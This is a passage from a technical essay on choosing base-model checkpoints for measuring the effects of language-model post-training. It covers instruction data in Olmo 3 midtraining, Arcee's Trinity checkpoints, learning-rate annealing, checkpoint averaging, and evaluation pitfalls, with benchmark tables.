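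| Format of the instruction data | GSM8K | CruxEval |
|---|---|---|
| No template or special tokens | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Chat template with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |
| Chat template written in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |

The model trained with special tokens kept producing them in its answers. Ettinger and colleagues attributed the collapse mainly to the scoring program, which could no longer extract the answers, so the score of zero doesn't mean that the model had forgotten arithmetic. They blamed the tokens, which pretraining had never used. The template itself was not the main problem, since the version in ordinary text lost only about three points on each test.

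The Olmo 3 team dropped the chat template and special tokens from the final mix and separated messages with blank lines, so a question and its answer look like ordinary text. Olmo 3 Base might therefore not respond to a chat template at all, and someone who used that response to check for instruction data would wrongly conclude that the model had trained on none.

Ettinger and colleagues also ran an intermediate version of midtraining with and without the instruction data and reasoning traces, keeping the total at 100 billion tokens. Including them raised the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7 and the scores on every other group of tests by between one and three points. The check for a template would not have detected these gains.

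Special tokens in the output are therefore good evidence of exposure, but their absence is only weak evidence against it. Each of the other checks is weaker on its own, and combining them helps less than it might seem, because web text about chatbots can produce several of these behaviors at once. If special tokens appear in the output and the report conflicts with that, that is a reason to ask the developer, but a few refusals shouldn't outweigh a detailed account of the data.

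### When there is no clean base

The first thing to look for is an earlier checkpoint from the same run, such as Arcee's TrueBase. If there isn't one, the options are an older model, a related model or a rebuilt base, and each changes what you can conclude from the comparison.

An older model has the advantage of predating most chatbot text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used OpenAI's davinci-002 as their most important base model when comparing human and machine writing styles in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*. They call the model relatively clean and compare it to "pre-nuclear steel", which was made before atomic tests contaminated the supply. They say one can't rule out that newer bases such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' outputs.

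Milička and colleagues gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with the real one. An older reference works well here because the question is how far each model departs from human writing. Subtracting davinci-002's score from GPT-4's wouldn't isolate the effect of post-training, since the two models also differ in their pretraining. OpenAI hasn't published davinci-002's weights, so researchers can study the text it generates but can't probe or diff the model. They should save its responses in case OpenAI withdraws access.

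A related open model is often the only choice when the developer has not released a base at all. Ettinger and colleagues point out that this is the case for Qwen 3 32B. The base models in their own comparisons include three possible stand-ins:

- Qwen 3 8B Base comes from the same developer and generation but is a quarter of the size.
- The base version of Qwen 2.5 32B matches on size but belongs to the previous generation.
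- Olmo 3 Base 32B matches on size and has public training data, but comes from a different developer.

None of these was the starting point for Qwen 3 32B. The best use of the 8B model is to compare it with its own post-trained version and report a result about Qwen 3 8B. Extending that result to 32B is a guess, and one to be careful with, because in the earlier measurements on OLMo 2, SFT had the larger effect at 7B and DPO at 13B.

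The remaining option is to train a finished model back towards plain text prediction. OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b in August 2025 only in post-trained form. Within two weeks, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that the researcher Jack Morris had produced a version called gpt-oss-20b-base. He used LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a small correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

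Here W is an original weight matrix, and B and A are much smaller matrices whose product has rank at most 16. Morris applied the correction to only three of the model's layers and trained about 60 million parameters, 0.3 per cent of the total, on some 20,000 web documents. Training took four days on eight GPUs.

The resulting model writes free-running text and no longer reasons step by step by default. In short tests, it reproduced passages from three of six books. But it sometimes still acts like a polite chatbot when a prompt labels the speakers "Human" and "Assistant". With the original chat template, it can also do reasoning tasks, though less well than before. Morris told critics that he had recovered the base model's distribution "with some error", and did not claim to have recovered its weights.

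The name is misleading for anyone choosing a reference, because gpt-oss-20b-base comes after the finished model. Let θ be the finished weights, R(θ) the weights after Morris's training, and m any measurement. The comparison gives

m(θ) − m(R(θ))

which is the effect of his extra training with the sign reversed. It equals the effect of OpenAI's post-training only if R(θ) scores the same as the lost base model, and nobody outside OpenAI can check that. What researchers could do is apply the same recipe to a model with a known base, such as Olmo 3 Instruct, and see how closely the rebuilt version matches Olmo 3 Base on the measurement they care about. A close match would support using the method on similar models, for that measurement only. The rebuilt model is on firmer ground as evidence of what survives post-training. If it can recite a book after 20,000 unrelated web pages, then the finished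 model's weights almost certainly still contained the book.

The wording of a result should name the reference and admit what is unknown about it:

| Reference | A claim it can support | A claim to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Released base with documented instruction data, such as Qwen2 or Nemotron 3 Ultra | "Post-training raised X relative to the released base, which had already trained on instruction data." | "X comes from post-training." |
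| Base whose developer rules out model-written data, such as MAI-Base-1 | "Post-training raised X relative to a base that, according to its developer, trained on no model-written text." | "The model learned X from nothing but web text and RL." |
| Released base with no account of its data | "Post-training raised X relative to the released base. Its developer does not describe the earlier data." | "The base model had seen no instruction data." |
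| Older model, such as davinci-002 | "The new model shows more X than davinci-002." | "Post-training increased X." |
| Related model, such as Qwen 3 8B for Qwen 3 32B | "Post-training raised X in Qwen 3 8B. No base is available to test this at 32B." | "Post-training raised X in Qwen 3 32B." |
| Rebuilt base, such as gpt-oss-20b-base | "A short fine-tune on web text reduced X in gpt-oss-20b." | "The original base model had less X." |

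## Using a checkpoint from before the learning rate was lowered

A pre-anneal checkpoint often predates the instruction data, so it may be closer to a plain text predictor than the released base model. It will also score worse on most tests, because it has trained on fewer tokens and its weights are still fluctuating at a high learning rate. Using it as the reference therefore adds the gains from the remaining tokens and the lower learning rate to the measured effect of post-training.

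### Arcee's two base models

In January 2026 Arcee released checkpoints from before and after the learning rate was lowered in a single training run. The model, Trinity Large, is a mixture-of-experts model with about 400 billion weights, 13 billion of which are active for any one token. Arcee published three versions: TrueBase, saved after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining; Trinity-Large-Base, saved after 17 trillion; and Trinity-Large-Preview, a lightly post-trained chat model. According to Arcee's announcement, *Trinity Large*, TrueBase was trained without instruction data or a falling learning rate.

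*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how the training data changed between the two base checkpoints. The second and third of the three training phases used the same kinds of data as the first, but with less general web text, more code, mathematics and science, and better documents within each kind. The report's 13:4:3 ratio between the phases puts the first change of mix at about 11 trillion tokens, while the announcement puts it at 10 trillion. Either way, TrueBase trained only on the first mix.

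Later in the run, the learning rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, then to a twentieth during the long-context extension. The extension's roughly 117 billion tokens included long documents, whole code repositories, instruction-style mathematics and code, and FLAN, a public collection of tasks phrased as instructions. The model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Base*, lists the instruction data as "None", although it counts the extension as part of the checkpoint's training. The technical report is the better source on this for anyone using Trinity-Large-Base as a reference.

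The card for the earlier checkpoint, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, has the same entry, which is easier to believe because TrueBase predates the extension. But data described as "no instruction data" can still include text written by language models. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data, generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for Trinity Large. About 6.5 trillion of them were web documents that language models had rewritten, sometimes as question-and-answer pairs and sometimes in a more instructive tone. Sirovatka and colleagues give no breakdown by phase, but if the synthetic text was spread evenly through the 20-trillion-token mix, TrueBase trained on about 4 trillion tokens of it. TrueBase may well have seen no chat transcripts, but it has probably trained on many examples of questions being answered. MAI-Base-1 is the cleaner model by this measure.

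Arcee had earlier published a pre-anneal checkpoint of a smaller model, Trinity Mini, which has 26 billion weights. According to its card, *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, the checkpoint had trained on 8.8 trillion tokens, including "significant amounts" of mathematics and code, but not on the final, high-quality mix. In the technical report, the model's three phases are 7, 1.8 and 1.2 trillion tokens long. The first two add up to 8.8 trillion, so this checkpoint comes from the end of the second phase, which already had extra mathematics and code. The Trinity Mini pre-anneal checkpoint therefore comes after the first of two changes of mix, while the Trinity Large one comes before any change.

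Arcee ran many of the same tests on both Trinity Large base checkpoints:

| Test | TrueBase | Trinity-Large-Base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 500 competition problems | 48.20 | 65.20 | +17.00 |
| MMLU-Pro, hard academic questions | 51.60 | 66.02 | +14.42 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 80.44 | 91.36 | +10.92 |
| MBPP+, short programs | 80.95 | 88.62 | +7.67 |
| MMLU, academic questions | 78.45 | 82.58 | +4.13 |
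| HellaSwag, everyday situations | 88.13 | 90.11 | +1.98 |
| WinoGrande, resolving pronouns | 81.45 | 80.82 | −0.63 |

The gains are largest in mathematics and hard academic questions, as one would expect if the change of mix caused them. But Trinity-Large-Base was also trained on 7 trillion more tokens and with a lower learning rate, and Arcee changed how it shuffled documents into batches before the third phase, so these scores don't show how much each change contributed.

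Trinity-Large-Preview scored 75.25 on MMLU-Pro. Post-training appears to have added 23.65 points when measured from TrueBase, but only 9.23 when measured from Trinity-Large-Base. Most of the 23.65-point gain came before post-training began. These figures are approximate because Arcee may have prompted the chat model differently.

### Why a lower learning rate raises scores by itself

Each training update uses a gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, computed from one batch of text. A different batch would give a slightly different gradient, so every update is partly noise, and the learning rate η multiplies the whole gradient, including the noise.

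A single weight x with loss ½hx², which is lowest at x = 0, shows the effect. Each update is

x ← x − η(hx + ε)

where ε is the batch noise, with variance σ². At a constant learning rate, x keeps jittering around 0. Its variance v settles at the value where

v = (1 − ηh)²v + η²σ²

which for a small η gives v ≈ ησ²/2h and an average excess loss of about ησ²/4. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth therefore cuts the excess loss to about a tenth, even if the data stay the same.

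Real networks are much more complicated, but there is evidence that they show the same effect. *Model Annealing* (2026) cites measurements on a small image classifier. When the learning rate was high, the average gradient over one pass through the data was almost at right angles to the average gradient over the next. The two would have pointed the same way if training had been heading steadily in one direction. According to *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024), it is widely observed in language models that a sharper cut in the learning rate brings a sharper drop in validation loss.

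*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that a higher learning rate during pretraining made the later anneal more effective, but only by "exactly the amount that the pretraining is worse". Two runs can therefore perform differently before annealing and equally well after it. If the reference checkpoint came from before the anneal, the run with the higher learning rate would seem to have gained more from later training, although the runs differed only in learning rate.

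Ettinger and colleagues cite that experiment to explain why they distrust mid-run scores. Annealing the 32B model at intervals was impractical, so they monitored it by averaging the weights of four checkpoints saved 1,000 steps apart.

Developers have combined the drop in learning rate with other changes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta finished pretraining by lowering the learning rate to zero, increasing the share of very high-quality sources and averaging the checkpoints from that phase. A checkpoint from just before that phase would differ from the released base model by the effects of all three changes.

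### A mid-run checkpoint against a finished smaller run

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) measured how far a checkpoint from a longer run falls short of a model trained fully on the same number of tokens. They trained one model on 160 billion tokens of educational web text and saved copies at 20 and 40 billion. They also trained separate models for exactly 20 and 40 billion tokens, each with a complete learning rate schedule. They gave the two copies and the two separate models the same brief SFT on 100,000 examples, then tested them on the two easiest levels of the MATH benchmark. In the table, "one try" is the model's single most likely answer, and "any of 16" counts a problem as solved if at least one of 16 sampled answers is right.

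| Model | Language tasks before SFT | Level 1, one try | Level 1, any of 16 | Level 2, one try | Level 2, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full run, 20 billion | 46.43 | 2.75 | 17.85 | 3.36 | 15.10 |
| Cut from longer run at 20 billion | 46.07 | 2.52 | 11.44 | 1.90 | 12.64 |
| Full run, 40 billion | 49.38 | 2.97 | 17.96 | 3.36 | 14.88 |
| Cut from longer run at 40 billion | 49.06 | 1.37 | 9.38 | 2.68 | 8.72 |

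The cut checkpoints did worse on every measure. Before SFT the gap was only about a third of a point, but afterwards the full 40-billion-token model solved nearly twice as many Level 1 problems in 16 tries. The checkpoint cut at 40 billion tokens did worse on these problems than the model trained fully on 20 billion. Judged only on the language tasks, the cut checkpoints would have seemed almost as good.

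These models are small and weak. With one try, the Level 1 gap at 20 billion tokens is about one problem, so the 16-try figures are better evidence. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to the missing learning rate decay and to data repetition that the cut checkpoints had not reached, but their comparison doesn't separate the two. It is also not settled whether annealing always helps later training. Arcee AI expects annealed checkpoints to fine-tune better, while Yano and colleagues claim the opposite for SFT in the title of their paper on learning rate schedules.

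TrueBase is also a checkpoint cut from a longer run, and it's probably weaker than a model that Arcee had trained and annealed for exactly 10 trillion tokens, though no one has measured by how much. This weakness matters less when TrueBase can already do something, because that shows neither annealing nor post-training was necessary for the ability. If TrueBase can't do it, the cause may be missing knowledge or only the lack of annealing.

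### Annealing a control on web text

The remedy is to give the reference an anneal of its own, without the data under study:

1. Start from the last checkpoint saved before the learning rate fell and before the data under study arrived.
2. Continue training a copy on ordinary web text, for as many tokens as the studied run spent on its new data.
3. Lower the copy's learning rate on the same schedule, to the same final value.
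4. Give this copy and the studied model the same tests, and use the copy as the reference.

Let P be the pre-anneal checkpoint, W the copy annealed on web text, and T the model annealed on the target data. For any measurement m,

m(T) − m(P) = [m(W) − m(P)] + [m(T) − m(W)]

The first bracket is the change that annealing and some extra web text would have caused anyway. The second is the effect of replacing web text with the target data. A study that uses P as the reference reports the sum of the two.

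Ettinger and colleagues built controls like this into the microanneals they used to choose Olmo 3's midtraining data. In the standard version, they combined 5 billion tokens of a candidate dataset with 5 billion tokens of web text, annealed on the mixture, and compared the result with a model annealed on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Datasets too small for this got a 5-billion-token version. The table shows one trial of each length. The reasoning data were synthetic worked solutions, and the Reddit data were multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from forum threads:

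| Test | 5 billion, web only | 5 billion, with reasoning data | 10 billion, web only | 10 billion, with Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 18.4 | 26.8 | 22.4 | 21.2 |
| HumanEval, short programs | 7.9 | 19.5 | 16.0 | 14.5 |
| MMLU | 55.2 | 53.7 | 55.6 | 58.8 |

The reasoning data raised scores by 8.4 points on GSM8K and 11.6 on HumanEval, but lowered them by 1.5 on MMLU. The Reddit questions raised MMLU scores and slightly lowered mathematics and code scores. A pre-anneal reference could easily have hidden those small losses, because annealing on almost any data tends to raise scores.

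The control run also has to be as long as the run it is compared with. The longer web-only run scored 4 points higher on GSM8K than the shorter one and about twice as high on HumanEval, though the two may have started from different pretraining checkpoints, so the extra web text may not explain the whole difference. If the longer run had been the control, the reasoning data would have seemed to add only 4.4 points on GSM8K and 3.5 on HumanEval.

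For its mathematics datasets, the same report instead measures gains relative to the model before annealing, according to a footnote. CraneMath, a set of mathematical web pages rewritten by a Qwen3 model, has a reported gain of 27.4 points on GSM8K. That gain includes whatever a web-only anneal would have added, so it doesn't show that CraneMath is three times as useful as the reasoning data. If a web-only anneal added 10 points, for example, the mathematics data would account for 17.4.

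Some of the other gains are measured against a third baseline, a microanneal on mathematics and code. Relative to that baseline, the part of the reasoning data that trains skills such as backtracking added about 14 points on a set of harder mathematics problems. Because the baselines differ, ranking the datasets by these gains will put them in the wrong order.

An outsider could make a control for TrueBase in the same way, though it would be expensive. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that lowering the learning rate to zero over 50 billion tokens gave the same training loss as lowering it over 100 billion. Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens in 33 days on 2,048 GPUs. If 50 billion tokens is also enough for a much larger model, the run would take a little over two hours on the same hardware. A researcher without DatologyAI's data mix would have to use public web text, which would itself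 change the training data slightly.

This short anneal would account for the learning rate but not for the other 7 trillion tokens. A control of matching length would need about two-fifths of the original run's compute. With the short version, the finding should be reported as "relative to a model annealed after 10 trillion tokens", because the difference from Trinity-Large-Preview would still include the effects of the later data phases. Longer controlled runs are more practical with smaller models.

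### Averaging checkpoints instead of annealing

Averaging the weights of several checkpoints from the constant-rate phase removes much of the same noise without further training. In the one-weight example, averaging n values of x from well-separated training steps divides the variance by n, so averaging ten checkpoints at the full learning rate gives about the same excess loss as training at a rate ten times lower.

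Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, work out the connection with annealing. Suppose θ₀ is a checkpoint and g₁, g₂ and g₃ are the changes that training subtracted before each of the next three checkpoints. The plain average of all four is

θ₀ − ¾g₁ − ½g₂ − ¼g₃

so the later changes count for less and less, as they would if the learning rate had fallen in a straight line. Unequal weights can imitate other schedules, such as a cosine curve. The match is only approximate, because in a real anneal each smaller step would alter the gradients that came after it.

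ByteDance's *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) shows how much this noise can lower benchmark scores. Averaging constant-rate checkpoints raised the HumanEval score from 31.1 to 36.6 for a model with 13 billion weights and from 54.3 to 61.6 for one with 100 billion, without new data or further training. Researchers who use a single unaveraged checkpoint as their reference could wrongly attribute a similar gain of five to seven points to post-training.

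The ByteDance team also continued the smaller model from 1.4 trillion tokens, once at a constant learning rate and once with annealing, for 250 billion tokens each. The averaged constant-rate model was clearly better than the annealed one at first and about equal to it later. To smooth a single run, the team chose a plain average of ten checkpoints, spaced about 8 billion tokens apart for the 13-billion-weight model and 80 billion apart for the 100-billion-weight one. Early in training, averaging over wide gaps made the model worse because the older weights were too different. *Extra-Merge* (2026) likewise found that plain averaging worked better than schemes that favor recent checkpoints, using a small GPT-2 model.

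It is less clear whether averaging can beat annealing. Tian and colleagues took a model with 16.3 billion weights that had trained on 10.2 trillion tokens, switched to high-quality data, and trained two branches for another 400 billion tokens, one with a falling learning rate and the other with a constant rate and checkpoint averaging. The best averaged model scored 63.95 across their benchmarks, against 62.67 for the best annealed one. NVIDIA did not see that advantage. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that averaged checkpoints scored better than individual ones while the learning rate was constant, but that the gap mostly closed during the final decay from 20 to 25 trillion tokens. Averages over 1 and 1.5 trillion tokens were no better than the annealed checkpoints. The two methods gave similar scores, which is enough for choosing a reference.

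To serve as a reference from before the switch to high-quality data, an average must include only checkpoints that predate the switch. Tian and colleagues' warmup-stable-and-merge method averages checkpoints from after the switch. This produces a good finished base model, but not a reference from before the switch.

Ant Group, where Tian and colleagues work, used the method for its Ling 3.0 models and published three checkpoints of each size, one from the end of pretraining, one from the end of midtraining, and one merged from the midtraining checkpoints. The first two are unannealed and have about the same amount of noise, so the difference between them reflects the midtraining data and extra tokens. The difference between the second and third comes mostly from removing noise. Trinity's releases don't allow this separation. But Ant Group published only one checkpoint from the end of pretraining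 for each size, so outsiders can't average out its noise and would have to anneal a copy on web text.

### Checking the learning rate phase of a checkpoint

Some releases label each checkpoint with its phase of the learning rate schedule. dlab-spp's *vanilla-3b-base* is a model with 3 billion weights, trained on about 500 billion tokens from a subset of Olmo 3's pretraining data. The release includes 11 checkpoints, each also labeled with its training step and token count. The nine from 49 to 442 billion tokens are marked "stable", and the two at 472 and 500 billion "linear decay".

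The publishers describe the whole run as standard pretraining on one data mixture, so comparing the checkpoints at 442 and 500 billion tokens shows roughly what annealing does without a change of data. The nine stable checkpoints are about 49 billion tokens apart, which is probably too far for averaging, given that a spacing of 8 billion worked well for ByteDance's smaller model. The release also leaves out the optimizer state, the running averages of past gradients that help set the size of each update. Anyone who continues training from one of these checkpoints has to rebuild that state, and should rebuild it the same way for the control and the studied branch.

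If a card has no such label, a researcher can compare the learning rate on the card with the peak in the technical report. TrueBase's card lists rates of 8 × 10⁻⁴ and 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the two optimizers Arcee used. Both match the peaks that Sirovatka and colleagues report, which supports the description "pre-anneal". The Trinity-Large-Base card lists the same two numbers as the rates of the constant phase, but the rates had fallen to a twentieth of those values by the time Arcee saved that checkpoint.

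## Measuring stage by stage with fully open releases

Five fully open releases include checkpoints from more than one stage of base-model training. The token counts come from a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues:

| Release | Base checkpoints, with tokens seen | What changes after the first checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | End of pretraining (4 trillion), three midtraining runs (4.05 trillion each), their average | Selected data, learning rate falling to zero |
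| Olmo 3 7B | End of pretraining (5.9 trillion), midtrained (6 trillion), long-context (6.05 trillion) | Selected data, then longer sequences |
| Marin 32B, from Stanford | Phase 3 (5.4 trillion), Mantis (6.5 trillion) | Falling learning rate, no long-context stage |
| Apertus 70B, from Switzerland | Phases 3, 4 and 5 (12, 13.5 and 15 trillion) | Falling learning rate in two steps, with long documents mixed into Phase 5 |
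| K2-V2 70B | End of pretraining (12.3 trillion), four midtraining stages (14 to 15 trillion) | Specialized data, reasoning and longer sequences |

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also released the larger pools from which they drew each stage's data, and small samples of the mixes. The midtraining sample has 10 billion tokens, enough to see what the data look like without downloading the full mix.

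*K2-V2* (2025), from the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining, midtraining and one round of SFT, with no DPO or RL. The pretraining data include about 950 billion words of question-answer pairs that a chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, wrote from web documents. So K2-V2's end-of-pretraining checkpoint has already learned from a chat model's writing, whereas Olmo 3's pretraining used natural text.

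### Finding the checkpoint for a stage

Hugging Face, the website that hosts these models, keeps several named versions of a model's files, called revisions. The model card *Olmo-3-1025-7B*, from Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), gives the naming convention for the base model. Pretraining checkpoints have names like "stage1-step10000", midtraining checkpoints begin with "stage2" and long-context checkpoints begin with "stage3". Code that doesn't specify a revision loads the main one, which is the released base. Someone who meant to use an earlier checkpoint but left out the revision would therefore get the released base as the reference, without any error message.

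The end-of-pretraining checkpoint is the stage1 revision with the highest step number. Sorting the names alphabetically can pick the wrong one, because "step9000" comes after "step10000". The names also don't include token counts. The 7B model trained on about 4 million tokens per step and the 32B model on about 8 million, so step 10,000 is roughly 40 billion tokens for the 7B and 80 billion for the 32B.

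Post-training checkpoints are named differently. Ai2's model card for *Olmo 3 7B Instruct* lists names like "step_300", which don't show whether the step belongs to SFT, DPO or RL. The 32B reasoning model has two finished versions, because Ai2 continued the RL run for another 21 days after the first release and called the result Olmo 3.1 Think. Researchers should report which one they used.

The older OLMo 2 names include token counts, as in "stage1-step10000-tokens21B", but are less regular. In a discussion on the OLMo 2 7B page, the user Neelectric pointed out that some pretraining checkpoints lacked the "stage1" prefix, and the reply confirmed it. Neelectric also found that most checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart, but a few came at irregular steps and seven expected ones, including step 100,000, seemed to be missing. For an evenly spaced series, it helps to list the revisions before choosing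 the steps.

For OLMo 2 1B, Ai2 reran the early part of training from the original starting weights and published those checkpoints separately. According to the model card, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, the rerun may perform slightly differently because training is not fully repeatable. Joining the two series could therefore put a small artificial jump in a graph. But both series include checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000, and comparing these pairs shows how much a measurement varies when the recipe stays the same.

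A developer can also replace the files behind a checkpoint. Ettinger and colleagues scored K2-V2 using a pretraining checkpoint uploaded in January 2026, after Olmo 3 came out. It's worth recording the commit identifier along with the revision name, because the identifier specifies the exact version of the files.

### What each stage does to the scores

Ettinger and colleagues ran the same base-model tests on the checkpoints at the end of each stage. The mathematics score below is the average of GSM8K, a variant of it called GSM Symbolic, and MATH:

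| Olmo 3 checkpoint | 7B, mathematics | 7B, code | 32B, mathematics | 32B, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 48.4 | 29.8 |
| Midtrained | 59.8 | 31.9 | 69.7 | 39.7 |
| Released base, after long-context extension | 54.4 | 30.6 | 61.4 | 39.7 |

Suppose a post-trained version of the 7B model scored 80 on the same mathematics tests. Its gain would be 56.5 points over the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and 25.6 over the released base. The difference between these gains is the same whatever the post-trained model scores, because the released base scores 30.9 points higher than the earlier checkpoint. The gain over the midtrained checkpoint would be 20.2 points, 5.4 less than over the released base, because the long-context extension lowered the score by that much.

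For the 32B model, using the end of pretraining instead of the released base as the reference makes a difference of 13.0 points. It was already much better at mathematics than the smaller model before midtraining, so it had less to gain. The two sizes were 24.9 points apart at the end of pretraining, but the released bases were only 7.0 points apart. A claim that post-training helps small models more could therefore depend heavily on the reference.

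Small differences in these scores mean little, because the same report gives slightly different mathematics scores for the same models elsewhere. There, the released 7B base scores 54.7 instead of 54.4, and the 32B base scores 61.9 instead of 61.4.

The same comparison in other families gives very different gaps:

| Model | Before the later base stages | Released base | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
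| OLMo 2 7B | 12.7 | 41.7 | +29.0 |
| Marin 8B | 11.2 | 39.4 | +28.2 |
| K2-V2 70B | 46.1 | 72.8 | +26.7 |
| Marin 32B | 25.8 | 49.3 | +23.5 |
| Apertus 8B | 19.2 | 29.3 | +10.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 34.2 | 40.6 | +6.4 |

So Olmo's 30.9 points aren't a reliable correction for a model whose earlier checkpoints are unavailable. The gap also depends on the skill. K2-V2's average on question-answering and text-completion tests fell from 77.1 to 69.4 in its first midtraining stage, then recovered to 75.6 by the end. On those tests, post-training would look slightly worse measured against the checkpoint from before midtraining than against the released base, and better measured against the one from the first midtraining stage.

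### Before midtraining or without instruction data

It would be easy to treat the end-of-pretraining checkpoint as "the model without instruction data", but Olmo 3's midtraining added much more than that. These are the shares of its 100 billion tokens, summed from the sources that Ettinger and colleagues list:

| Material | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.4% |
| Code | 20.0% |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2% |
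| Synthetic question-answer pairs | 13.9% |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% |
| Instruction data | 6.1% |
| Scientific papers from PDFs | 5.0% |

Most of the instruction data came from Flan, a public collection of tasks also used in Trinity Large, and the rest came from the SFT data for Tülu 3. The reasoning traces came from nine sources.

In the matched test described earlier, leaving out the instruction data and reasoning traces lowered the mathematics score by 5.6 points. The 7B model gained 36.3 points over the whole of midtraining. The two figures aren't exactly comparable, because Ettinger and colleagues ran the matched test with an earlier version of the mix and an earlier pretraining checkpoint. Still, the instruction data and reasoning traces seem unlikely to account for most of the gain.

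Two further trials point to the mathematics data instead. A model trained with more web text, question-answer pairs and instruction data, but no mathematics, code or reasoning traces, scored 27.5 on mathematics. A model trained with more mathematics, code and reasoning traces, but no question-answer pairs or instruction data, scored 60.8. The final mix scored 57.3 in the same comparison. Instruction data was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a good mathematics score.

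A study of instruction data therefore needs a reference that went through midtraining without that data. Using the end-of-pretraining checkpoint would attribute the effects of the mathematics, the code and the better web pages to the instruction data. The matched model was still trained on some assistant-like text, because its mix contained synthetic questions with answers. Researchers can decide whether to count those as instruction data, but they should state their choice.

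A stage can also raise a score partly because its data resemble the test. For Olmo 3, the developers generated 100 new problems from each of the 7,500 training examples in MATH, one of the three tests in the mathematics average. They also searched the midtraining data for copies of test questions and found complete validation or test sets in some sources. For DROP, a reading test, they removed more than 60,000 training examples. They compared runs with and without the contaminated data and found that contamination had inflated some scores, including DROP and MATH, but GSM8K scores were better after the cleaning.

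A researcher who wants to know whether midtraining improved mathematical ability in general should therefore add tests that the developers didn't use when choosing the data. Ettinger and colleagues held out four such tests until the end, including a set of DeepMind mathematics problems. Running them on the stage1 and stage2 checkpoints would take little compute.

### Keeping base and chat tests apart

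The Olmo 3 report gives MATH scores of 43.8 for the 32B base model and 96.2 for Olmo 3.1 Think 32B. The 52.4-point difference isn't a reliable measure of what post-training added, because the base model was tested with a suite for models that continue text and the Think model with a suite for assistants, which uses different prompts and scoring. The Think model can also write a long reasoning trace before it answers.

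The prompt alone can greatly change a base model's responses. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* reports that when the Olmo 3 base model was asked questions directly, only about 55 per cent of its responses contained an answer a program could extract. Presenting the same task as a page of worked exam solutions for the model to continue raised the figure above 99 per cent.

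Suppose a base model solves 60 per cent of mathematics problems correctly when its answers are readable, but only 55 per cent of its answers are readable. It scores 33 per cent. If SFT then teaches it only to finish every answer in the expected format, its score rises to 60 per cent, and a before-and-after study would show a 27-point gain in mathematics.

It is safest to run both checkpoints with both kinds of prompt and report all four scores. If that isn't feasible, changes within one set of tests are still comparable. Ettinger and colleagues used such changes when choosing their midtraining mix. They tested each candidate as a base model, gave it a quick round of SFT, and then ran the chat tests. Between the first and third candidates, the base average rose from 49.7 to 50.7, but the average after SFT rose only from 35.2 to 35.3. The fifth candidate averaged 53.1 as a base model and 37.3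 after SFT. Evidently, some improvements in a base model carry through post-training better than others.

### Merged checkpoints and stages that change several things

The Olmo 3 32B table above hides an extra step. The midtrained score of 69.7 belongs to the average of two runs, which scored 66.8 and 65.4 separately. Averaging therefore added between 2.9 and 4.3 points without any further training. (The report's text gives the smaller of these figures for one run but 1.6 for the other, which doesn't match its own table.)

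It's best to count the merge as a step of its own. Taking the better run, the change from the end of pretraining to the released base is

18.4 (midtraining) + 2.9 (merging) − 8.3 (long-context extension) = 13.0

The merged checkpoint is the right reference for the long-context stage, because that stage started from it. Measuring when during midtraining the model learned something requires checkpoints from one of the two separate runs, since neither run passed through the merged weights. The released 32B base is also an average, of the last three long-context checkpoints, so it doesn't match any single training step.

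The 7B model avoids this problem. Merging brought it no similar gain in early trials, so its midtrained checkpoint comes from a single run. This makes it the better choice of the two for a study that follows one model through training. OLMo 2 7B is less convenient because its midtrained checkpoint averages three runs. Ettinger and colleagues list a total of 4.15 trillion tokens for it, which counts all three runs, but no single run trained on more than 4.05 trillion.

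A stage can also change several things at once. Besides the data, Olmo 3's midtraining changed the learning rate, whose effects the previous section covered. The long-context extension changed the sequence length, the documents, the learning rate and how the model encodes the positions of distant tokens. The 5.4-point drop in the 7B model's mathematics score could come from any of these changes.

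Ettinger and colleagues have some evidence that the documents matter. In short trials of 10 billion tokens, a mix with two-thirds long documents lowered scores on a selection of base tests by 2.5 points, while a mix with one-third long documents lowered them by 0.8 points. They used the second mix, but these trials don't show what caused the rest of the mathematics loss.

Other developers combine the changes differently. Apertus introduced long documents while the learning rate was falling for the second time. K2-V2's learning rate fell to a hundredth of its peak before pretraining ended, then stayed low and constant during midtraining. "The effect of midtraining" therefore refers to a different quantity in Olmo, Apertus and K2-V2, even when the tests are identical.

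Post-training stages also involve choices. For the 32B model, the team tried four learning rates for SFT, then evaluated and merged checkpoints before the next stage. The published SFT checkpoint's gain therefore includes any improvement from picking the best result.

### Do explanations become more faithful?

Three studies from 2026 show what the stage checkpoints can reveal, and how much depends on where the comparison starts. The one with the earliest starting point is by Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked whether a model's explanation of its answer helps an observer predict the model's other answers. In one task, a model reads a description of a patient, decides whether the patient has heart disease, and explains why. A second model, the predictor, then guesses what the first would say about a patient who differs in one or two features.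 It guesses once with the explanation and once without. The score is

NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

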